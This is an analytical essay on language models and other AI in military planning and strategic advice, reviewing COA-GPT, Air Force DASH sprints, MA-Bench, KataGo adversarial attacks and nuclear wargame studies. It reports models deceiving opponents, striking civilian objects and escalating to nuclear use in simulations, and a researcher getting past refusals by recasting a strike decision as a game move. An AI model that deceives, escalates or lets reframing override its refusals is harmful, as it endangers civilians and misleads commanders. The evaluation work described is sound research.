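A constraint removes a bad plan only if somebody has entered the constraint and the program has the data to apply it. If nobody has entered the steep bank into the program, six useless plans stay on the list and look as good as the others.

The number of possible plans soon becomes too large to list. If each of 16 friendly units could attack any one of 17 enemy units, there would be 17 to the power of 16 plans, or about 50 billion billion. A program can generate every course of action only if the plans are described very coarsely, although Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate them all if it has good data on routes and forces. Search programs therefore look at a small share of the possibilities, for example by starting with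 a decent plan, changing one order at a time and keeping the changes that help. For some problems, such as pairing weapons with targets, optimisation methods can find the best answer without trying every pairing, provided someone has first given each pairing a numerical score.

A language model instead writes a plan from a description of the situation, in seconds, without comparing it with millions of others. Unlike a search program, it can use information in ordinary prose, such as a commander's remarks. It can also write an order that no unit could carry out, so its plans need to be checked against the same constraints.

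A program can analyse the surviving plans by simulating each battle many times, varying such things as how often weapons hit. If a plan succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, the program reports a 70 per cent chance of success, meaning success against the simulated enemy. In Park and colleagues' design, the simulated enemy follows whichever plan the software rates most likely. The final stage compares the plans on their probability of success, the damage the force using them would probably suffer and their reliability. Park and colleagues also want the screen to show how the program arrived at each result and in which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage.

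### What language models miss in the order

All the later stages depend on the mission analysis, and Park and colleagues think it demands more precision than any other stage. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do it. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model checked each brief against points the experts had listed, 1,257 in all.

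The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the points right. Across all the models, answers included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts, and 33 per cent of those the models had to infer. At least six in ten failures were omissions. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although the commander's whole approach depended on that. A reader would find no false sentence to correct, and the staff would develop plans without the missing idea.

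Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their briefs. Across five models, it raised some scores and lowered others, by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1. Content filters can also stop a model from finishing a brief, which a headquarters would want to find out before a war. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off every brief it wrote on one crisis and four out of five on another.

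Nobody knows how a human staff would score, because the experts graded briefs but wrote none. The grading is also partly a matter of opinion. When four military planners marked the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26, and the grading model agreed with the majority on 78 per cent of the rest. The 62 per cent figure therefore can't show that a model is worse than a human staff. The drop from stated to inferred points is better evidence, because it appeared in every model.

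### COA-GPT

The best-documented program that writes tactical plans with a language model is the Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built the original version on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without further training. They supplied the information it needed in the prompt, including a few sentences of doctrine on forms of attack and defence, the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit with its type and position.

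The program was tested in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The program could order each unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its order until the battle ended. The enemy behaved simply. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings, and its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

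A person could look at the plan on a map and type corrections. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to assign one bridge to the scout unit alone and send the remaining ground units, in two groups, towards the enemy's artillery. For each version of the program, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times.

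Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. The corrections raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version still scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, although the expert's scores varied more. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the earlier systems did. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

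The expert steered the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave its orders once at the start, so the comparison doesn't really set one planner against another. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this difference may explain the program's extra losses. It also makes a score within 3.4 per cent of the expert's more impressive. But part of that score is due to whoever thought of the two corrections, and fixed instructions written for one battle can't show how the program would perform if a commander gave it bad ones. Goecks and Waytowich say the program can adapt to new forces and terrain without retraining, which is plausible for a language model, but all their results come from one map and one enemy.

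By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a testbed in which researchers can swap components. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, considers communicating intent clearly to machines across a team of soldiers and systems a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory tried letting leaders at several levels draw on a shared map. A drawn arrow shows a program where a unit should go, but leaders may still need words to explain why. In its account, published during the exercise, the Army predicts planning in seconds instead of hours or days but gives no results on the quality of the plans.

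### Who decides what a loss is worth

The score used in COA-GPT's test battles reflects a judgement about what matters. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. A plan that destroys 14 enemy units and loses 10 of its own therefore scores the same as one that destroys 6 and loses 2, though many commanders would strongly prefer one result to the other. The rule as published also gives no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

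This isn't a mistake peculiar to COA-GPT, because any program that puts plans in a single order has to trade one good against another. A simple formula shows how much depends on the trade. Let p be a plan's chance of success, L its expected losses in soldiers killed or wounded, and w a weight that fixes how much each loss counts:

Score = 100 × p − w × L

Suppose plan A sends the whole brigade against the rail junction at dawn, with a 70 per cent chance of stopping the trains and 40 expected losses. Plan B sends a small force to cut the line farther north, with a 55 per cent chance and 10 expected losses. If a plan's score is its percentage chance of success minus w points for each expected loss, plan A scores 70 − 40w and plan B scores 55 − 10w. Plan A therefore ranks higher only when w is below 0.5.

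| Weight on each loss | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 53 | A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 38 | 47 | B |

Plan A raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points but adds 30 losses, or two per point. The ranking therefore depends on whether a better chance of stopping the trains justifies the extra losses. The answer depends on what will happen in the besieged city if the trains get through, and on what else the division will have to do next week with its remaining soldiers, so data about bridges, weapons or terrain cannot settle it.

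If the developers choose the weight given to casualties, they in effect decide how many casualties an operation is worth without knowing about that operation. A program could instead learn the weight from commanders' past choices, but those commanders had different objectives. The staff could propose a weight before planning starts, but the commander should choose it.

The commander may find it hard to choose an exact weight, since few people know whether theirs is 0.4 or 0.6. The program can instead show the point at which the ranking changes. For example, plan A might be better if she would accept two more casualties for each extra point of success, and plan B otherwise. She can debate that trade-off with her staff, as she could without a machine.

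Errors in the simulation also move the break-even point and can reverse the ranking. If plan A's real chance of success is 62 per cent instead of the simulated 70, A is better only when w is below about 0.23. A commander whose weight is 0.3 would see A ranked first, by 58 to 52, even though B is slightly better. An error of eight points would be easy to make when the enemy's behaviour is a guess.

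Even with the right weight, the formula would be incomplete. Ten expected losses could mean about ten casualties whatever happens, or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 200 soldiers, and a commander with no reserves may care a great deal which it is. The formula also leaves out civilians. A developer could add a term for them, but an attack that the law forbids has to be removed from the list, however well it scores.

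When a language model ranks plans without a formula, no one can look up the weight it gives each factor. COA-GPT's prompt required an acceptable plan to balance cost and risk against the advantage gained, but did not specify how much each should count. Testers could estimate the model's weights by having it choose between many pairs of plans like A and B and finding where its preference switches. They would also have to check whether rewording the question changes where it switches.

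### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most often quoted figures about machine planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software teams work alongside military operators in Las Vegas for about two weeks and build tools for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight.

DASH-1, in April 2025, concerned which actions are possible, permissible and desirable when something on the battlefield needs attacking, rescuing or resupplying. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews first worked through a scenario without help and then through similar ones with the new tools. Average decision time with the tools was about a seventh of what it was without them. The software responded to more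 than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, at a similar error rate. But the crews always used the tools second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run it, said the human staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools made ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Claude added that not all of the machine's plans were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

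A sensor that can't see through cloud is easier to overlook than an order to send tanks on an air mission, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target can all be right and the plan still fails on a condition that the software didn't consider. That condition is like the steep bank that nobody had entered in the river example. Claude reasonably blamed the two-week schedule for the missing checks, and developers can add a rule for cloud. But they have to anticipate each such condition, or discover it when an experienced officer notices a bad plan.

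If that officer takes a minute and a half to check each plan, ten plans take her 15 minutes, and the headquarters saves hardly any time. She could check only the top three in under five minutes, but then she relies on the program to rank good plans first. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take over seven hours to check at the same pace. Generating so many options is useful only if software can do most of the checking too.

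The same official account rates the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which sounds better than Claude's remarks. Both could be true, because people under pressure also choose the wrong weapon. The account adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. This suggests that the faults were easy to fix once found, but also that three in ten recommendations were wrong without the change.

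### The 97 per cent result

At DASH-3, in September 2025, six companies and a military team built tools that generate whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. According to the official results given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took less than a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

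Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual performance data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the operators often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet so that its software could read them.

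Some of these conditions may be realistic. Wars do present tired people with unfamiliar problems, which makes a tool that keeps track of every page of a briefing valuable. The operators also weren't all novices. Ohlund says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that they were a mix of junior and senior people. The data preparation is harder to defend as realistic, because a company can't send engineers to tidy the spreadsheets every time the situation changes. The operators might also have done better if someone had organised the 20 pages for them.

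The 97 per cent is also the rate for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent is the rate for all the human plans. The gap would probably be smaller if the best tool were compared with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Neither account gives the number of plans used to calculate the percentages. If 48 per cent means 12 plans out of 25, the true rate could be from about 30 to 67 per cent. That is still far below 97, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the conditions of the contest are a stronger reason to doubt the result.

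DASH-3 also provides little evidence that the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. An operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

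A fairer experiment would have three groups of experienced crews, one working alone, one with a tool, and one with only well-organised data. Each group would face familiar and unfamiliar problems, and judges would score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The third group's results would show how much of the tool's advantage comes from well-organised data.

Later experiments have been larger but have produced fewer public figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one in May 2026 that combined software from the first three sprints. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that decisions again seemed to be much faster. After another sprint in July 2026, Ohlund said the series was moving on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI,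 Space Force integration*. The official report on that sprint has no figures comparing people with machines. Such figures will be harder to produce for ambiguous problems, because judges can't simply mark a plan valid or invalid when the question is which risk to take.

### What viability leaves out

A viable plan is one that the forces could carry out with the fuel, time and weapons they have, though it may still lose. A frontal attack across open ground against machine guns, for example, can be viable in this sense. "Tactically valid" presumably rules out the worst plans of this kind, but the Air Force hasn't published how its judges applied the phrase.

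Viability also doesn't show whether a plan serves the purpose of the operation. The division could easily move to a safe village ten miles back from the river, so a program that always suggested this would have a viability rate close to 100 per cent, but the trains would keep running. Viability doesn't show whether a plan is better than the alternatives either. Plans A and B are both viable, and the commander needs help choosing between them.

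A higher rate of viable plans matters less when the staff has time to check them. Suppose a staff makes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. In practice the figure would be lower because the plans would share some mistakes, but a commander carries out only one plan, so one viable plan among three is enough if the staff can tell which it is. If there is no time to check, the commander would be far better off with the tool whose plans are viable 97 per cent of the time. DASH-3's result is therefore most relevant to decisions that leave only minutes for planning.

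A plan's performance against an enemy who responds to it is the hardest thing to test. COA-GPT's opponent followed a script, and the accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3 report whether plans were valid but not who would have won. Goecks and Waytowich list an enemy with its own intentions and strategy as a goal for future simulations.

### The five abilities in these tests

These experiments give some evidence on each of the five abilities, though none was designed to measure whether a program could answer a commander's questions about its plan. The best results are for adapting a plan. COA-GPT correctly rewrote its plans in seconds when someone told it to redirect the aviation or split the ground force. But that person had already noticed the problem and worked out the solution. A harder test would be to tell the program only that a bridge had collapsed and see whether it changed the right orders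 and left the others alone.

Goecks and Waytowich take the same corrections as a sign that the program follows a commander's intent. But an instruction that names the units, the bridge and the targets is closer to a detailed order. Intent would be something like "keep the enemy's artillery from reaching the bridges", leaving the program to find a way. In MA-Bench, the models did fairly well at carrying forward higher headquarters' mission and intent, earning 66 per cent of the points, but the Cuban example shows that they can repeat a purpose without connecting it to the plan.

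A commander also needs to know what would change a recommendation. The closest measures in MA-Bench are how well models list the information she must have before deciding, and when and where she will have to decide. The models included only 31 per cent of the required points on information and 38 per cent on the timing and location of decisions, two of their weakest results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that models describe a situation much better than they anticipate the decisions it will require. Older kinds of software may do better, because a program that can simulate a plan can also lower the crossing rate step by step until the plan fails, and report that rate.

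Models also scored poorly on recognising the limits of the available information. The experts listed mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. In the part of the brief that sets out the known facts, models made 44 per cent of the mistakes they could have made. A planning program that received such a brief would give a rumour about the enemy's reserves the same weight as the measurements of a bridge.

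Almost no research covers how these systems give reasons for their plans. COA-GPT was prompted to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, and it produced a short description of its strategy. The experiment scored how the units fought but not the explanations. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, prefers to keep the uses of AI narrow enough for officers to have a good idea of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Officers can then catch bad plans without reasons from the machine, but they can use it only for problems they already understand.

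### Thunderforge

The most ambitious promises concern Thunderforge, a planning prototype from Scale AI and its partners. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that awarded the contract, says Thunderforge will combine language models with simulations and wargames played by AI agents. The unit's announcement, quoted in Defense One (2025), lists the system's uses as campaign development, allocation of resources across a theatre of war, and strategic assessment. Lovelace (2025) reports that the agents would also refine proposed courses of action. Doug Beck, then the unit's director, said in ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use* that the system would help forces plan and adapt "at machine speed".

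The buyer made these statements before the product was finished, and gave no test results with them. The Pacific and European commands are due to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). They plan campaigns involving many countries, so a record of matching weapons to targets in Las Vegas wouldn't show much about how well the software would serve them.

MA-Bench is more relevant, because it covers planning at about that level and three of its four authors work for Scale AI. The company has a planning product to sell and therefore an interest in the results, but to their credit, the researchers published modest scores along with the documents and the graded briefs. However, they tested models that received all the documents in a single prompt. Thunderforge is supposed to divide the work among several agents and check it in simulation, which might catch some of the omissions.

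Different uses of narrow AI call for different degrees of trust. A program can work out whether there are enough tanker aircraft to refuel a bomber force across the Pacific, and a planner can check the arithmetic. No similar calculation can show whether moving those tankers forward would deter an opponent or convince him that an attack was coming.

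## Advice on strategy

Machine planners have done best on problems that a staff can check by calculation. A strategic decision, such as whether to move tankers forward, depends on how the opponent would react, and the opponent may not know that yet. Evidence about strategic advice comes mostly from games and simulated crises, in which programs have sometimes played brilliantly and sometimes made mistakes that a competent amateur would have avoided.

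### From a strike plan to a strategy

The Korean War shows how strategy differs from tactics. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, a United Nations force under American command fought to drive the invaders out. By October it had done so, and its aim expanded to unifying Korea. China warned that it would fight if American troops entered the North. Washington mostly took this for a bluff, and General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that Chinese intervention was unlikely. In late November a large Chinese army attacked and drove the UN force back south of Seoul. Truman's government gave up on unification, and in 1953 the two sides signed an armistice that divided Korea near the old border.

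In October 1950, during the Korean War, a tactical planner could have checked whether the available lorries and fuel would support an advance to the Chinese border. A strategist also had to ask how China would respond. Records of earlier wars offered little guidance, since no army had made a comparable advance when both sides had nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. The result took decades to judge. Many Americans saw the war as a stalemate in 1953, but it looked more successful once South Korea had become rich and democratic. The war's aim also changed twice in about six months, so even a perfect plan for October's aim would have been wrong by January.

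Planning at the operational level falls between these extremes. Hochfellner (2026) explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that an operational headquarters has to coordinate several lines of effort. Reinforcing one may win a local success but leave another too weak to continue. Software can help calculate what each line needs, but how much each is worth depends on the strategic aim.

In an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Johnson, the critic of automated OODA loops, lists some of the questions that remain for top leaders: which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, when a state should seek peace instead of escalating, and what to do if allies disagree. More data might inform the answers, but governments would still have to choose them.

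### Why a simulator can't supply the score

Suppose a staff thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of war next month if the tankers stay where they are. If they move forward and the opponent takes this as a sign of resolve, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If he takes it as preparation for an attack, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Let q be the probability that he sees it as preparation for an attack:

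Chance of war if the tankers move = 0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

Moving the tankers reduces the danger only if q is below about 0.29. A simulator could play out the crisis 10,000 times, but the simulated opponent would misread the move at the rate its designers had set. More runs would make the result more precise but would not show whether that rate was realistic.

Designers of war simulations, unlike weather forecasters, can rarely check their models against events. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. Johnson points out that the problem is worse for nuclear crises, where data is so scarce that a machine would have to learn from simulations how an opponent might behave.

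Even an accurate prediction can be bad advice. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the prediction came true when he lost his own empire.

### AlphaStar and Cicero

Games avoid these difficulties because their rules define winning, so they are a good test of whether a program can have strategic skill without the understanding a commander needs from an advisor. AlphaStar, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, the game that Army researchers later modified to test COA-GPT. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other, but see only the parts of the map near their own forces.

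DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using recordings of nearly a million human games. DeepMind then set up a league in which many versions of the program played each other and adjusted their play according to whether they won or lost. Some versions were trained only to exploit weaknesses in the main ones, which had to learn to defend against those attacks. In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server, with limits on how fast it could act, and was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

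The professional player Grzegorz Komincz lost all five games of a series against different versions of AlphaStar in December 2018, but beat another version in a live match in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of its base, and the program kept turning its army round to chase them. Most good players would have left some defenders at home. AlphaStar also could not explain its moves, and nobody could tell it halfway through a game that a draw would now be enough.

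Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, had to deal with people as well as armies. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero combined a language model with planning software:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
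2. The planning software looked for a better move, taking account of what the other players wanted but staying fairly close to how people actually play.
3. The language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan.

Staying close to human play was important because a program trained only against itself can learn to play in ways that human allies don't understand. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

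Cicero shows that a program can use conversation to predict and influence what people will do, which is part of strategy. But its planner had a fixed score to maximise, and its language model mostly put the planner's choices into words. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, sees both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive in such systems. A player can deceive an ally on the last turn of Diplomacy without later consequences in the game, but a government that deceives an ally may have to deal with that ally for decades.

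### The weakness in the Go programs

The plan that Kellin Pelrine used to beat a leading Go program comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues. They took a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program could use the copy to predict KataGo's replies when choosing a move. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human player.

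The attacker didn't play good Go, but it got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. A strong human player would count the empty points next to the stones, see that they were running out and respond. KataGo had probably learned a way of judging groups of stones that works for ordinary shapes but fails for rings, which rarely came up when it played itself. Despite its enormous skill, it couldn't apply the idea of a safe group to a slightly different case, which someone who understood the idea could do.

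KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One trained the program against a series of new attackers, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers won more than three-quarters of their games against each defended program, mostly with variations on the ring.

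Go has simple, fixed rules and no hidden information, and its programs can train on millions of games. If developers struggle to remove a known weakness from a Go program, they can't safely assume they have removed the unknown ones from a military planner. The Go result also supports using machines as advisors instead of players. A decent player working with KataGo could have spotted the ring, while KataGo would have found better moves than that player in almost every other position. This arrangement works only if the person is good enough to see the trap and confident enough to overrule a stronger player.

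### Language models as leaders

Since 2024 researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises, usually by having them act as national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which a single model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored every action by its severity. Most models escalated and some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

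Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models agreed with the experts in many broad respects, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the choices it made for them.

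Drinkall examined which targets models would attack. In 90 simulations set in three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall's average score for expected harm to civilians rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A lawyer who approved a model's first few recommendations could therefore miss a change later in a long crisis. The tests used ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall doesn't claim that they predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

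Payne's 2026 study used newer models and recorded their reasoning in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one without telling the opponent.

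At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

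GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. With so few games, a split this lopsided in either direction would happen about 6 per cent of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways. But the models' written reasoning supports the idea that facing certain defeat by a fixed date made GPT-5.2 more willing to use nuclear weapons.

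The predictions are probably the most useful part of the study for judging advice, since commanders often ask their staffs what an enemy will do next. The models were usually fairly accurate but sometimes failed badly just before a surprise attack. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's history of empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. A commander who received only the prediction would have missed the warning in Gemini's full assessment.

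The missing concessions are harder to interpret. A leader has to pick one action, but an advisor can offer several, so a model that would never choose to give ground might still list it as an option. Payne's models were also playing characters, with instructions such as a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Even so, a staff that wants to know how to end a crisis should probably ask the model explicitly for options that involve concessions, because it may not recommend any otherwise.

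### Language models as advisors

Two studies from August 2026 asked models to recommend actions instead of taking them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers changed the country being advised and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to every model five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

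The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often to North Korea. This could reflect prejudice or a sensible response to North Korea's position, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their design. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

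The researchers changed only the order of the options, yet all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. A commander who asked the same question twice could therefore get different advice without any new information. Human staffs disagree as well, but the officers on each side can usually say why. The study had no human group, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent.

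*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt can also change the advice. Nine models advised one of two invented countries in the last round of a game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, the other side couldn't retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt didn't mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of two models launched.

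| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Level | 93 | 17 | 100 | 93 |
| Winning easily | 40 | 0 | 100 | 97 |

When Sonnet was winning easily, telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese mentioned the moral cost of a launch more often, but Touchent doesn't claim to have shown that this caused the restraint. A headquarters could change the advice it gets by revising its prompt template, and two allies could get different advice from the same model.

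Several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Under the game's rules, launching was always the best move. The launch rates therefore don't predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis, but they show what can happen when a model follows a score that doesn't count the people who would die.

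All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, but in Payne's games without a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time. In Jensen and colleagues' study, no model recommended nuclear options in more than 23 per cent of its escalation answers. A model's willingness to escalate clearly varies between studies, so a buyer could not look up a single figure for it before choosing an advisor.

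It is hard to say whether newer models give better strategic advice. Payne's models tracked their opponents' reputations and planned deceptions, which is more sophisticated play than the sudden escalation in Rivera and colleagues' simulations. But the studies used different scenarios and measures, so they don't show a trend towards restraint or aggression. Both the older and the newer studies found large differences between models and sensitivity to wording. Rerunning the 2024 scenarios with current models would be a better test of progress.

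### "Centaur in Training"

The US Army War College found more basic problems when its staff used a planning tool, Scale AI's Donovan, in a realistic exercise. In May 2025, officers of US Army North, the Army headquarters responsible for defending North America, played a week-long classified wargame with the tool. *Centaur in Training* (William Barry and Blair Wilcox, 2025) describes the results, using "centaur" to mean a team of a person and a machine. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) summarises three problems with the software.

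Donovan couldn't calculate reliably. If officers asked how long a movement would take, it guessed an answer from its data. Suppose a column of 1,200 vehicles travels 300 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, with one vehicle every 50 metres. The first vehicle arrives after ten hours, but the column is 60 kilometres long, so the last arrives two hours later. An answer of "about ten hours" would look reasonable but could leave part of the force on the road when the commander expected it to be ready.

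The tool was also poor at reasoning about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. Its third weakness was that it couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless someone managed this for it. Developers can solve much of the first two problems by connecting a language model to a calculator and mapping software. Memory may be a more serious problem for strategic advice, because a campaign can last for months. If an ally refuses the use of a port in the first week, the tool needs to account for that in the tenth.

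Donovan had not improved by December 2025, according to Wilcox and Pfaff, partly because the contract that paid for its licences didn't allow the government to fund further development. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology in general has advanced since the exercise. In Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox describe work to make outputs more predictable and say that testing by experienced wargamers has validated its use. They support combining language models with software that follows explicit rules, including for strategic work. The War College planned another strategic wargame for spring 2026, which would have been a natural retest, but its results don't appear to be public.

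### Wider options and a machine opponent

Optimists can accept most of these criticisms, because a machine doesn't need good judgement to be useful. A tired staff may consider only two or three plans and give little thought to the enemy's reply. A language model can suggest more plans and play the enemy as often as the staff likes. Occasionally, a suggestion might be as unexpected and as good as AlphaGo's Move 37. Payne argues that models could play thousands of simulated crises to test ideas about deterrence, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning resembles people's and where it differs.

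Military colleges have begun to try this. War Room (2026) reports that the Army War College uses language models to write detailed scenarios for its wargames. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes student officers at that college meeting in November 2025 to check an AI's version of the enemy's reaction. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how instructors prepared students for a wargame that month. The students' two hours of training included telling the model to use set tables for missile calculations, which is a simple remedy for the guessing that Barry and Wilcox found.

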